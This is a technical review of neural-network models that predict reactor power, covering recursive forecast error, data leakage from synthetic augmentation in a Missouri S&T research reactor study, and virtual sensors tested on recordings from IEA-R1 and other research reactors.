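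Recent studies are more careful to keep test data separate from training data. Kwon and colleagues divide 20 load-following scenarios into 16 for training, two for validation and two for testing, explicitly to prevent leakage. Judging by the scenario labels, each test case combines a daily schedule and a power level that both occur in training, but never together. Their paper describes a design and has no accuracy results yet. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) studied severe accidents in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* and held back 1,100 complete scenarios out of 11,000. They split the remaining data at random into training and validation windows, so, as they point out, those two sets share scenarios.

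### A day of load following in four milliseconds

A group that includes engineers at Framatome, the French reactor builder, has published the most relevant work on load following. Framatome is developing the Operator Assistance Predictive System, which uses a simulation of the core to find control strategies and recommends them to operators. In *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models* (2025), Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis tried to replace the slowest part of that simulation with a neural network.

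The researchers simulated a core with six layers, each with its own neutron density, iodine and xenon. Neutrons respond within a fraction of a second and xenon over hours, which is awkward for a conventional solver because it must take steps of a thousandth of a second or less to follow the neutrons. The researchers trained a transformer to estimate the neutron density in the six layers, while an ordinary integration routine advanced the slower quantities. A transformer is a network that processes a whole sequence at once and calculates how much weight to give each moment. This one was physics-informed, meaning that the training loss also penalized outputs that violated the reactor's equations.

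The researchers trained the network on 315 simulated transients and tested it on 79 others, each 24 hours long in one-minute steps. The network computed a full day in 3.8 milliseconds, compared with 5 seconds for the reference solver. The average error was 0.13 percent of nominal power, though the paper labels this figure a mean squared error. If that label is correct, the typical error is closer to 0.36 percent. Either error would be small next to the power changes in the paper's example, where power drops from 100 percent to 70, rises again, and then falls to 50.

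The network takes turbine power over the day as an input and predicts only how that power divides among the layers, which is close to what a French crew needs to know. The main simplification is that the boron concentration, which real crews adjust, stays fixed all day.

### Forecasts built on earlier forecasts

A network that predicts one step ahead can produce a long forecast if its output goes back in as the next input. This is recursive forecasting, and it works as follows:

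1. The network receives the latest measurements and the planned actions, and predicts the reactor's state one step later.
2. The program drops the oldest measurement from the input and adds the prediction as if it were a measurement.
3. The network predicts the following step from this mixture.
4. The program repeats the cycle until it reaches the end of the forecast. After a few steps, the input contains only predictions and planned actions.

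Suppose a reactor is going to stay at 80 percent power, and a one-minute network always predicts 0.1 points too high. It first predicts 80.1. For the second minute it starts from 80.1 instead of 80, and adds another error of its own. The error after each step is

eₙ₊₁ = a × eₙ + 0.1

where a is the share of an existing error that survives to the next step. If a is 1, the error simply adds up, to 80.2 after two minutes and 81 after ten. If a is below 1, old errors fade, and if it is above 1, they grow by themselves.

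| Minutes ahead | Errors fade (a = 0.9) | Errors persist (a = 1) | Errors grow (a = 1.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 35.4 |

(Error in points of full power.)

The three networks have identical one-step errors, so a test one minute ahead would give the same result for all three. If the one-step error were random instead of always high, the errors in the middle column would grow more slowly, typically reaching 0.8 points after an hour. A network that imitates a reactor well should also reproduce the reactor's response to a disturbance. Errors in total power should therefore fade at high power, where heating limits them, and persist at very low power.

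Jeong and colleagues measured this growth in networks that imitate an accident simulation over 72 hours. They studied a loss of cooling at a Korean reactor rather than a load change, but the mechanism is the same. The average error of the recursive forecast was 3 to 6 times the one-step error with hourly steps, 13 to 16 times with 15-minute steps, and 38 to 46 times with five-minute steps. Shortening the steps from an hour to five minutes reduced the one-step error from 0.0070 to 0.0022 of each variable's range, because less happens in five minutes than in an hour, but it made the long forecasts, which an operator would use, less accurate.

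Training the network on some of its own predictions is a partial remedy for the errors in long forecasts. In ordinary training, every input is a true value, so the network is never trained on the slightly wrong inputs it receives in use. Jeong and colleagues replaced the most recent true value with the network's own prediction in up to half of the training cases. The average error of the long forecasts fell by 38 percent, and the share of scenarios in which the forecast was worse than a flat line at the scenario's average fell from 9.7 to 3.2 percent. The one-step error barely changed. The researchers caution that the two training procedures also differed in other settings. Even with the improved training, the error grew about fiftyfold between the first step and the last.

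For these forecasts, the researchers also supplied information that an operator may not have: the times at which pumps and valves would operate later in the accident, taken from the simulation's log. When they withheld this information from an earlier version of the network, by freezing the equipment in its initial state, the forecasts became useless. For a load change, the equivalent information is the planned movement of the rods, which the crew knows, and the responses of the automatic controls, which the crew can only predict.

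The study by Kolaja and colleagues shows the same growth over months. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control which information it keeps from earlier steps. The network predicts a pebble-bed reactor's reactivity from the reactor's operating history and measurements of the fuel leaving the core. Each step is normally about six and a half days, because the fuel takes around two months to pass through.

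They trained it on 33 simulated operating sequences and report an R² of 0.9914 for reactivity on the test data. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. They again split the data by sample, and each sample is a window of eight steps. Windows that start one step apart share seven steps, so the R² may well overstate the network's accuracy. The researchers also held back one entire sequence, on which the network followed the general trend of reactivity but missed finer variations.

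They then tested forecasts 20 steps ahead, after a large change in one of the controls. Accuracy declined further ahead, because the network also had to predict future fuel measurements itself. It did well when power fell, a case that the training data covered thoroughly. It had less relevant training data for control rod insertion, since most of the simulated start-ups emphasized withdrawing rods.

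A forecast can go wrong without looking wrong. In a second experiment, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis used XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, to predict the whole core ten minutes at a time. Repeated over a day, its forecasts of iodine and xenon drifted. In one example the predicted water temperature and rod position shifted away from their true values after about 13 hours, and the other variables shifted in step with them, as they would in a real reactor. Nothing in the shape of the curves would have warned an operator. (The method was also no faster than the conventional solver.)

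In live use, each new measurement can replace the corresponding prediction, which stops the error from building up. This helps a display that shows predictions a minute ahead, but not a crew that has to choose a plan for the next 24 hours before any measurements from that period exist.

### Does the network need a memory?

Researchers have applied feedforward networks to load following since at least the 1990s. In *Application of Neural Networks to Analyze Load-Follow Operation*, Seong, Lee and colleagues (1999) trained four networks on a three-dimensional core simulation. Two estimated the power distribution, one estimated the axial offset (the axial power difference as a share of total power), and one estimated the reactivity. A separate procedure calculated xenon levels, so the networks did not need any memory.

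More recent designs include the reactor's history in the network's input, because xenon depends on it. Bang and Kim use an LSTM to process the history and a transformer to determine the rod speeds. Kwon and colleagues compress the 60 readings from the past ten hours into a short list of numbers, which the network receives along with the present state. *Accelerating Long-Term Xenon Dynamics Prediction* (Gong and Li, 2026) combines two kinds of recurrent network to forecast xenon itself.

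The clearest comparison comes from the Framatome work. In *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization*, Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on simulated 24-hour transients in ten-minute steps. They used a fifth of the 10,000 transients for validation. They limited each network to 30,000 adjustable parameters and made 100 attempts to find good settings for each kind.

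| Network | Mean squared error | Effect on the cost of a control plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward | 2,038.9 | 71 percent higher |
| Recurrent | 1,697.1 | 69 percent higher |
| Transformer | 34.8 | 85 percent lower |

The last column covers the use of the network in planning. An optimization program searches for the rod movements that minimize either deviation from the target axial offset or changes in boron. The figures compare the results, after five rounds of improvement, of a search that starts from the network's suggestion and one that starts from no rod movement. The feedforward and recurrent networks gave such poor suggestions that starting from no movement was better.

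The researchers attribute the failures to long-term dependencies that small feedforward and recurrent networks did not capture. Missing history cannot be the whole explanation, because the simulated state includes the iodine and xenon in every layer and so already contains the information that earlier states would add. Giving the transformer a longer history also brought no significant improvement. The weaker networks may have failed mainly because errors built up over 144 recursive steps. A quick comparison in the 2025 study, reported without numbers, also suggests this. Its feedforward networks could not reproduce the neutron behaviour, and its LSTMs accumulated more error over long forecasts.

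The ranking is less clear in the accident study, where Jeong and colleagues compared their transformer with results from earlier work on the same simulations. At 15-minute steps, the transformer's average one-step error was 0.0032, against 0.0053 for an LSTM and 0.0050 for a convolutional network. A convolutional network is a feedforward network that applies the same small set of weights along the sequence. This one took the last three readings as inputs and did slightly better than the LSTM, even though it has no memory of its own. At hourly steps, two hybrids of convolutional and recurrent networks had lower average errors than the transformer.

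A feedforward network can be adequate for a short forecast if its inputs include the relevant history. El-Sefy and colleagues considered anything more complex unnecessary for their 80-second runs, and their results support that. For a whole day of load following, the evidence favours transformers, but most of it comes from one group with one simulated core. The comparison could come out differently in a real plant because no instrument measures the xenon in each layer. The network would need either a separate estimate of the xenon or enough history to make up for the missing measurement.

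### Planning at short notice

The 2026 study also shows why a faster network would be useful even when a simulation takes less than a second. Its simplified simulation treats the neutrons as always in balance, as the prompt-jump formula does, and runs a simulated day in about a third of a second. But one search for a good plan requires more than 3,000 simulated days and takes about 20 minutes, which may be all the notice a French crew gets when the grid operator changes its request.

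The transformer is 100 to 500 times faster than the simulation. Beja-Battais and colleagues run the optimization program with the transformer for at most a twentieth of the available time, then continue from the result with the full simulation. After an abrupt change in the load schedule, the median cost after five rounds was 91 percent lower than with a search started from scratch. The usual shortcut, starting from the previous plan, lowered it by 31 percent. These figures come from 20 runs, and in the worst run the transformer's suggestion raised the cost by 15 percent.

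An operator could not rely on the network's initial plans without checking them against the full simulation. When the researchers ran this check, 35 percent of the plans violated the constraints, which include the limits on axial offset. After five rounds of correction, 5 percent still did, and after ten, none did.

### A good copy of an imperfect model

A test on simulated data measures how closely a network reproduces the simulation and how much time it saves. Close agreement and time savings may be enough to make the network useful if the full simulation checks every result, as in the planning method above. But the simulation also differs from the real plant, and a test on simulated data cannot detect that difference. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis acknowledge that their simulated data may contain biases but do not pursue the question.

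A detailed simulation of Idaho State University's small teaching reactor overestimated the worth of the fine control rod by about a quarter. A network trained on that simulation could reproduce every held-out simulated transient without error and still overestimate the rod's effect by the same amount. More simulated data would not help, because every run contains the same mistake.

Simulations also leave things out. Kolaja and colleagues' simulation does not calculate how the core's temperature changes with power, so it does not realistically represent the feedback that normally limits a power rise. Kwon and colleagues keep the boron constant, although the reactor they intend to represent uses it. Simulated readings are also cleaner than real ones unless researchers add noise, as Kolaja and colleagues did by introducing average errors of 2.5 to 10 percent in the measurements of used fuel.

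Researchers can use plant measurements in training, in testing or in both. Some train on synthetic data and test on a real reactor. In *Research on Fast Search Method of Rod Position in Peak Load Regulation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network on measured axial offsets combined with calculated core conditions, and compared its predictions with measurements from 26 load-following manoeuvres at a Chinese M310 pressurized water reactor. The average deviation was −0.084 percent, with 95 percent of deviations between −1.746 and 1.578 percent, and each prediction took about 40 milliseconds. If the 26 manoeuvres were not used in training, these deviations are more informative than a smaller error against a simulation, because they include errors in the core calculation.

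## A network tested on logged power changes at the Missouri research reactor

Operators at a small reactor in Missouri recorded the power and rod positions in a paper log when they changed the reactor's power in 2013 and 2014. Daniell et al. (2025), in *Digital Twin-centered Hybrid Data-driven Multi-stage Deep Learning Framework*, used 542 of those changes to test a neural network that predicts the power at the end of a change. The network chose the correct one of five power bands about 96 percent of the time, and its estimates of the final power had a mean absolute percentage error of 2.3 percent.

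The test uses readings from a real reactor, but the researchers made their training examples from the same 542 power changes. The 2.3 percent error is almost certainly a percentage of the logarithm of power. At full power, an error of that size would put the prediction off by a quarter to a third in kilowatts.

### The reactor and its logs

The reactor belongs to Missouri University of Science and Technology (Missouri S&T), in Rolla, and the NRC's *Renewed Facility Operating License* limits it to 200 kilowatts of heat. (The University of Missouri has a separate 10-megawatt reactor, listed by TRTR, the association of US research reactors.) The Missouri S&T reactor sits in a pool of water that cools it by natural convection. It has no turbine, so it lacks the steam-side effects that complicate prediction at a power station. According to Taber (2023), *Recent I&C Improvements at the Missouri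 S&T Reactor*, students do most of the operating, and the reactor has a very active training programme for them.

Four rods control the core. According to Missouri S&T, three are safety rods of steel containing boron, which make coarse adjustments and shut the reactor down. The fourth is a regulating rod of plain stainless steel, which makes fine adjustments. An automatic controller can move the regulating rod to hold the power at a value the operator sets.

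Daniell et al. left out shutdowns and any change that took longer than an hour. This removes most of the xenon build-up during a change, though xenon from earlier running can still affect where the rods end up. The core also changed over the two years. The researchers put fuel use at 13 percent of lifetime burnup, and the staff rearranged the core three times. In October 2014 the regulating rod's worth fell from 0.293 to 0.232 percent in reactivity, then rose to 0.26 percent a week later with the next arrangement, so the same rod movement had a noticeably different effect depending on the date.

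### Making thousands of examples from a few hundred

Since 542 examples are few for training a neural network, the researchers generated synthetic ones. Their program works like this:

1. It picks a logged change at random.
2. It shifts every rod slightly, in both the starting state and the final state. On a scale from 0 (fully inserted) to 24 (fully withdrawn), the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.15 for the safety rods and 1.5 for the regulating rod. The program can also push all three safety rods a further 0.3 in or out.
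3. It adjusts the starting and final powers to suit the shifted rods, using a version of the prompt-jump relation.
4. It checks that no rod has left its range, that power is at most 200 kilowatts, and that the shift is worth no more than 50 cents, beyond which the relation fails.

The researchers then removed examples until each power band had the same number. They trained the networks on two thirds of the remaining examples and used the other third for validation. They tested the networks on the logged changes themselves.

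The third step is physically flawed because the prompt jump is only the first part of a power change. The network therefore trains on powers that are not quite final.

The code that the researchers printed with their manuscript has two further problems, which they do not mention. It inverts the prompt-jump relation, so with correct reactivities, withdrawing a rod would lower the calculated power. It also multiplies each rod's height on the 24-point scale by what appears to be the worth of the whole rod, which makes the reactivities 24 times too large. The figure for the regulating rod must be a whole-rod worth, because the licence allows that rod no more than 0.7 percent in total. With reactivities this large, the inverted formula gives a rise in power when a rod is withdrawn, but a much smaller one than the correct formula would give. For example, if all the rods are halfway out and the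 strongest safety rod moves out by 0.15, the correct calculation gives a rise of about 4 percent, while the printed code gives about 0.5 percent.

The fourth step doesn't work as printed either. When a sample fails a check, the code lowers the loop counter to repeat it, but this has no effect in a Python `for` loop, so the rejected sample stays in the data. If the researchers ran exactly this code, their data include samples they meant to discard, and nearly all the synthetic examples are poor substitutes for new observations because their powers are within a few percent of the logged change they came from.

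### A classifier that feeds a regression network

The model has two stages, both feedforward networks. The first is a classifier, which sorts cases into categories instead of producing a quantity. It receives the starting power and the rods' starting and final positions, and in some versions also whether power is going up or down. Some versions replace the rod positions with the reactivity that the rods contribute. The output is five probabilities that add up to one, for final powers

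- below 90 watts,
- from 90 to 900 watts,
- from 900 watts to 9 kilowatts,
- from 9 to 90 kilowatts, and
- from 90 to 200 kilowatts.

The second stage is a regression network, which predicts the power as a number. It takes the same sort of inputs plus the classifier's five probabilities. Reactor power at Rolla ranges over several powers of ten, and the probabilities are meant to make the prediction easier by indicating the approximate power.

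That is plausible, but the reported results do not include a regression network without the first stage. The closest evidence comes from Daniell, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Stage Neural Network Architecture for Improving Continuous Prediction Reliability*. They built a related model as a single network, with one hidden layer used for both classification and regression. They report that it predicted power significantly better than a plain regression network but classified less well than an ordinary classifier. Their abstract gives no figures.

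The researchers trained six classifiers for the 2025 study. Four processed the starting and final states separately before combining them. The other two mixed all the inputs from the first layer onward.

| Classifier | States processed | Rod information | Direction given | Accuracy on synthetic check set | Accuracy on logged changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | Separately | Reactivity | Yes | 85.7% | 96.9% |
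| b1 | Separately | Height | Yes | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| c1 | Separately | Reactivity | No | 87.1% | 94.1% |
| d1 | Separately | Height | No | 81.9% | 92.4% |
| e1 | Together | Reactivity | Yes | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| f1 | Together | Height | Yes | 64.3% | 68.6% |

The researchers published another set of classifier results, with accuracies from 92.0 to 98.1 percent, so the accuracy of any one design is less certain than figures given to a tenth of a percent imply.

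The biggest difference in the table is between separate and mixed inputs. Daniell et al. conclude that keeping the states separate helps a network with a physical problem, but their stopping rule could also explain the difference. It ended training when accuracy had not improved by half a percentage point within five passes through the data. The two mixed networks stopped after 6 and 9 passes, compared with 11 to 15 for the others, so they may have needed more training. When the researchers tried both arrangements again in the second stage, they found little difference.

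Reactivity worked better than rod height as an input in every matched pair. Each rod's worth changed when the staff rearranged the core, and rod heights alone don't indicate which arrangement is in place. Converting heights to reactivity includes that information in the input. This takes the staff little extra work, because the licence already requires them to measure the rod worths after every rearrangement. The researchers add that reactivity would let a later model account for experiments in the core or absorbers in the fuel, which also add or remove reactivity.

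Giving the network the direction of the change as an input raised accuracy by 2.8 points in the reactivity version and lowered it by 3.8 points in the height version. The drop has no obvious physical cause, so differences of this size between models may be mostly due to chance.

The researchers selected classifier a1 as the final model because it did best on the logged changes, which were the test set. Classifier c1 did best on the check set, which exists for making such choices. Because the researchers used the test set to choose a1, its score on that set is somewhat inflated. If they had used the check set to choose, the reported accuracy would have been 94 percent instead of nearly 97.

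The four regression networks had MAPEs from 2.32 to 7.72 percent, and using reactivity as an input again gave lower errors than using rod height. The versions that used height predicted poorly around 0.4 on the network's output scale, which is close to 200 watts. Classifier d1, which also used height, did poorly in the same region, recognizing only 77 percent of the changes that ended between 90 and 900 watts.

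### What 2.3 percent means in kilowatts

The regression network does not work in watts. Its output is

x = ln(P) / ln(200,000)

where P is the power in watts. This turns 200 kilowatts into 1, 20 kilowatts into 0.81, 2 kilowatts into 0.62 and 200 watts into 0.43. The scaling is sensible for training, since otherwise the loss would depend almost entirely on changes near full power and the network would have no reason to tell 20 watts from 200. But a percentage of x is not a percentage of P.

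Daniell et al. do not state whether their MAPE refers to x or to the power in watts, though several details suggest x. They write that incorrect predictions could reach an error of 20 percent, and they suspect that the clustering of the logged powers is the cause. Neighbouring clusters differ by a factor of ten, which is a distance of 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, close to the reported 20 percent. In watts, mistaking one cluster for the next would give an error of 90 percent if the prediction were too low and 900 percent if it were too high.

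The training losses support the same reading. The loss is the average absolute error in x, and its lowest values on the check set were between 0.054 and 0.065. Those values correspond to errors of about a factor of two in watts, although the reported loss may include a penalty that discourages large weights, in which case the real errors were smaller. Networks with errors close to that size on synthetic data are unlikely to come within 2.3 percent in watts on real data.

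Converting the error takes one line. If the prediction of x is too high by a fraction e, then

ln(P_predicted) = (1 + e) × ln(P), so P_predicted / P = P^e

The factor depends on the power itself:

| True power | Factor for a 2.32% error | Factor for a 7.72% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 W | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| 200 W | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| 2 kW | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| 20 kW | 1.26 | 2.15 |
| 200 kW | 1.33 | 2.57 |

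An average-sized error for the best model is therefore a factor of 1.19 at 2 kilowatts and 1.33 at 200 kilowatts. The actual errors are probably uneven, with many predictions closer than this and a few wrong by a whole band. The researchers note that the logarithmic scaling makes the prediction error much larger, apparently meaning toward the top of the range, but they do not carry out the conversion. The journal abstract gives the 2.3 percent without mentioning a logarithm.

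The network's last step is a sigmoid, whose output cannot exceed 1, and 1 stands for 200 kilowatts. The researchers chose the sigmoid so that no prediction would exceed this maximum. At full power, the network can therefore err only by predicting too little. When the reactor settles at 200 kilowatts, a 2.32 percent error means a prediction of 151. The limit also makes the network useless for warning an operator about too much power, because it would predict 200 kilowatts or less for a plan that would take the reactor to 250.

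The reactor has ample protection against such a mistake. Under the licence, the control system must start driving the rods in at 120 percent of full power at the latest and shut the reactor down at 150 percent, or 300 kilowatts. Even at 300 kilowatts, the metal around the fuel stays well below 105 °C, and its safety limit is 510 °C. An error by a factor of 1.33 is therefore only a nuisance at the Rolla reactor, but a reactor that runs closer to its limits would have much less room for it.

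### Testing on the parents of the training data

Daniell et al. say the noisy synthetic data helped the network generalize and reduced the risk of overfitting, but their test can't show either. The training set contains no logged changes, but it does contain slightly shifted copies of them, which the researchers made before setting any changes aside for testing. This is data leakage, though less obvious than splitting a transient second by second between training and test sets, and the researchers don't discuss it.

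The problem is well known in other fields. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan documented various kinds of leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. A common kind occurs when SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples by interpolating between real ones, is applied before the data are split. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) reproduces eleven medical studies with the synthetic examples created either before or after the split. Creating them before could produce an AUC of 0.95 on a supposedly held-out test set. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. In chemistry, *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) reports substantially higher scores for a model when test molecules had been used to build its synthetic training data.

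To avoid this problem, *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) recommends splitting the data first and generating synthetic samples only from the training portion. It also recommends keeping all samples derived from one real case together when dividing that portion further. The Missouri study did neither. Its check set also contains samples derived from the same logged changes as the training examples, so it could not have revealed that a network was memorizing those changes.

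In the classifier table, all six networks did better on the logged changes than on the synthetic check set, a1 by 11 points. Networks usually do worse when they move from artificial data to real data. Here the synthetic examples are scattered around the logged ones, so each logged change is surrounded by training examples, which makes it easier to classify. The mix of bands doesn't explain the gap for a1. The check set had equal numbers in each band, and a1's accuracy on the logged changes is still 96.4 percent when they are weighted the same way.

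This does not show how much the leakage inflated the results. The noise in the rod positions may itself make the synthetic cases harder, and the networks trained for at most 15 passes, which limits memorization. Students practising the same manoeuvre would also log many nearly identical changes, so even a proper random split would put some close matches in both the training and test sets. Training only on changes from before October 2014, and on synthetic examples made from them, could answer the question by leaving the later changes as a clean test. That test would also be harder, because the core was different by then.

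### The reactor's physics or the operators' habits

Operators tend to choose round numbers, so the logged powers cluster at 20 watts, 200 watts, 2 kilowatts, 20 kilowatts and 200 kilowatts. Each of the five bands contains exactly one of these values. Once the classifier has found the right band, the regression network may get close to the correct power just by predicting that band's usual value.

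A simple lookup table that converts a1's chosen band into that band's usual power might predict as well as the regression network. If every change ended exactly on a cluster value, the table would be wrong only when a1 chose the wrong band. Assuming also that each band has the same number of changes and that every miss lands one band away, a1's error rates in each band would give the table a MAPE of about 1.7 percent on the logarithmic scale, compared with 2.32 percent for the best regression network. Real changes do not all end exactly on a cluster value, so the table would do worse than this in practice. The study reports no simple baseline, so we don't know whether the table would do worse than the network.

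The researchers acknowledge part of this, saying that the clustering lets the regression network rely heavily on the classifier and that more varied final powers would force the regression network to use more of the physical information. They also included the starting power partly because operators favour certain round numbers, which would give the network common "jumping off points". They do not test whether the classifier itself depends on operators' habits.

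At very low power, the rods' final positions do not determine where power settles, so the same positions are possible at 20 watts and at 200. Yet a1 identified 96 percent of the changes that ended below 90 watts and 92 percent of those in the next band, so it must have used other information. The starting power and the direction of the change could supply much of it, if an operator who raises power from 20 watts usually stops at 200. Xenon or the state of the core could also help, if training sessions at different powers tended to fall on different days. Memorizing logged changes would also improve the results.

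At the top of the power range, rod position can help the network identify the power level, because a warmer core needs its rods further out to stay critical. The results partly fit this explanation. Even e1, the mixed-input classifier, recognized 88 percent of the changes that ended above 90 kilowatts, compared with 30 percent of those that ended between 90 and 900 watts. Classifier d1 also did best in the top band, but it did nearly as well in the lowest band, where this temperature effect cannot help.

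A network that has learned the students' habits will keep making good predictions if the same students keep making the same changes. It will predict poorly on unusual changes, which are the ones for which an operator would most want a prediction. Researchers could measure how poorly from the existing logs by reporting the error separately for changes that ended well away from the five cluster values, next to the errors of the lookup table and of a rule that picks the most similar earlier change.

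### At the console

Suppose the reactor is steady at 2 kilowatts and a student plans to raise the power. The student enters the current and planned final rod positions, the starting power and the direction of the change. A program converts the positions to reactivity using the latest measured rod worths. The classifier might then assign a probability of 90 percent to the band from 9 to 90 kilowatts and 8 percent to the band below it, while the regression network predicts 21 kilowatts. If the student was aiming for 20 kilowatts, the plan looks reasonable. If the most probable band is the one above 90 kilowatts, either the plan or the inputs are wrong, and it's worth finding out which before moving a rod.

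The band is more useful than the number for this purpose. In the researchers' own test, the band was right most of the time, and mistakes were usually in a neighbouring band. The student could also use the probabilities to judge when to distrust the answer, provided that bands given 90 percent turn out right nine times in ten, which would have to be tested separately.

The planned final position is awkward because an operator normally decides on a power, not on a set of rod positions. The student either moves the rods until the power is right or sets the power and lets the automatic controller position the regulating rod. The final rod positions in the log therefore result from the chosen power. The network has learned which power goes with a given set of final positions, which isn't the same as learning what will happen if someone puts the rods there and waits. The difference is serious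 at low power, where a rod left slightly too far out keeps the power climbing past the predicted level.

The network may be better suited to checking a change that has already happened, much like a virtual sensor. By then the final positions are known, and a large gap between the predicted and measured power could reveal a slipped rod indicator or a mistyped log entry.

The network also does not predict how long a change takes or how high the power rises during it. The licence limits how fast power can rise by setting minimum values for the reactor period. The control system must block further rod withdrawal by the time the period falls to 30 seconds, begin inserting rods by 15 seconds and shut the reactor down by 5 seconds. At a steady 30-second period, going from 2 to 20 kilowatts takes 69 seconds. The network gives the same prediction for two plans with the same start and finish, even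 if one would trigger the 15-second rod insertion partway through.

Operators already do this kind of calculation by hand. NRC's *Examination Report No. 50-123/OL-25-02* (2025) includes a question for trainees at this reactor about how long power takes to quadruple with a period of 27 seconds. The answer is 37.4 seconds. A support tool would be more helpful if it combined that calculation with a prediction of the end state.

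Daniell et al. suggest that a time-series network could forecast the course of the power, with the end-state prediction as the level that the curve approaches, or that the existing network could learn to predict the time needed as a second output. They also propose placing the network inside an automatic controller, which would use it to check where each action leads before taking the next. Their abstract describes "real-time, synchronized predictions" as part of a digital twin, but their manuscript leaves practical integration to future work, and the reported test used only old logs. They also expect such a tool to help operators decide "minutes to hours in advance", but the test data excluded every change longer than an hour.

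## Tests on recordings from other research reactors

The Missouri researchers used the same logged power changes to make their training examples and later to test the result. Researchers at other reactors kept training and test data further apart. A Brazilian group trained networks on one run of a reactor and tested them on five others. Idaho researchers trained a network on simulated runs and tested it on recorded operation. A Russian group trained on five start-ups and tested on a sixth. A fourth study, at Purdue University, models a real reactor but uses no recordings of its power.

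| Reactor | Job | Training data | Test data | Horizon | Error | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEA-R1, Brazil | Virtual sensor for power | One 64-hour run | Five other runs | None (present value) | MAPE under 0.5% in validation, 30% to 200% in tests | A sensor's scale changed between runs |
| AGN-201, Idaho | In effect, a virtual sensor for power | 180 simulated runs | Recorded operation | None (present value) | MAPE 4.1% to 4.4% | One input nearly duplicates the target |
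| PUR-1, Indiana | Solving the point kinetics equations | The equations, applied at 32 moments of a simulated transient | 127 other moments of the same transient | None (reactivity known throughout) | 0.3% to 0.9% on average | No recordings, and a new network for every transient |
| IBR-2M, Russia | Time-series forecast of the slope of power | Five recorded start-ups | One other start-up | 5 to 10 seconds | No figure given | No comparison with a simple forecast |

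### A rescaled sensor at IEA-R1

IEA-R1 is a 5-megawatt pool reactor in São Paulo that first ran in 1957. Its data system records 58 quantities twice a minute, including temperatures, rod positions, radiation levels and several measurements of power. Wu and Conti (2026) wanted a backup for individual sensors. In *Application of Feedforward Neural Networks for Virtual Sensor Implementation in Nuclear Reactors*, they trained a small feedforward network for each sensor to estimate its reading from a few of the others.

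The training run had no recorded faults. For testing, Wu and Conti picked runs with problems, including two emergency shutdowns, a loss of cooling flow, an unexpected drop in power and faulty readings of a rod's position. In two of the test runs, the reactor operated for eight hours a day instead of around the clock, as it had in the training run.

The researchers first gave the power network the control rod's position and the demanded power as inputs, but training failed. It succeeded when they switched to the position of a safety rod and a second power measurement, based on radioactive nitrogen-16 in the cooling water. The MAPE was then 0.46 to 0.48 percent in validation but 30 to 200 percent in the five test runs.

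The original validation figure made the network look more accurate than it was. Wu and Conti smoothed each signal with a 15-reading moving average, then trained the network on randomly chosen moments of the run and validated it on the rest. Neighbouring smoothed readings share 14 of their 15 raw values, so many validation readings were nearly identical to readings in the training set.

Most of the error in the tests has two other causes. One is that, after the first test run, somebody changed the scale of the power sensor that the network imitates. In the later runs, the network's output still followed the ups and downs of power but was consistently off. Suppose a sensor now shows 80 where it used to show 100, and 40 where it used to show 50. A network trained on the old scale still gives 100 and 50, both 25 percent too high. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions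 in training and those in use, and it can happen without any change in the reactor.

If the staff know about the new scale, they can fix the problem by multiplying the output by 0.8, but they may not know about it. The network for radiation in an exhaust duct had similar offsets in four of the five test runs, and Wu and Conti found no record of a recalibration. A program could calculate a new correction factor at the start of every run, which would remove both offsets. But it would also hide any real sensor drift since the last run, and detecting such drift is one of the main reasons to have a virtual sensor.

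The second cause is the way MAPE is calculated. No test run had a MAPE below 30 percent, not even the first, which came before the change of scale and in which the researchers describe the network's accuracy as high. They point to the periods when the reactor was off. When the true value is near zero, even a tiny error is a very large percentage of it.

For example, a recording might contain 1,000 readings. In 950 of them, the reactor is at 90 percent of full power and the network's error is 0.5 percent of the reading. In the other 50, the reactor is shut down, the sensor shows 0.1 and the network predicts 1.0, an error of 900 percent.

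MAPE = (0.95 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 900) = 45.5 percent

The average error is only 0.47 percentage points of full power. If the idle sensor shows 0.01 instead of 0.1, the MAPE jumps to about 495 percent, although no operator would notice the difference. At exactly zero, the MAPE is undefined. The network for a safety rod's position had the same problem even in the training run. The best version was within 1 percent for most of that run, but the candidates' MAPEs ranged from 30 to 127 percent because the rod sits at zero at the beginning and end.

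Wu and Conti could have avoided this by reporting the error as a percentage of full power or by leaving out the readings from idle periods. They did neither, so it is unclear from their power figures how much of the 30 to 200 percent error would matter to an operator.

Two temperature networks stayed accurate in all five test runs. The MAPE was 0.8 to 2.6 percent for water in the middle of the pool and 0.3 to 0.6 percent for water entering the decay tank, where the water goes after leaving the core. When cooling flow was lost, the decay tank network followed the rise in temperature with a small delay.

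A further test makes that success less impressive. The researchers raised one input at a time by 10 percent and observed the effect on the output. Raising the temperature at the tank's outlet increased the inlet network's error to 9.8 percent, while raising its other input, the temperature at the pool's surface, left the error at its usual level. The network had become little more than a copy of the outlet thermometer. That would also explain the delay, since water reaches the outlet after it passes the inlet. Wu and Conti also conclude that one sensor merely duplicates another and adds no real redundancy.

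All the networks, even these two, did worse during start-ups, shutdowns and other power changes. For predicting power changes, this matters more than the averages. The researchers attribute it to the single training run and recommend sorting the data by operating condition and adding physics to the networks.

Networks can predict accurately on new runs, at least for a steadier quantity. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) describes earlier networks for SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, that accurately predicted how neutrons were distributed along the height of the core in operating cycles not used for training.

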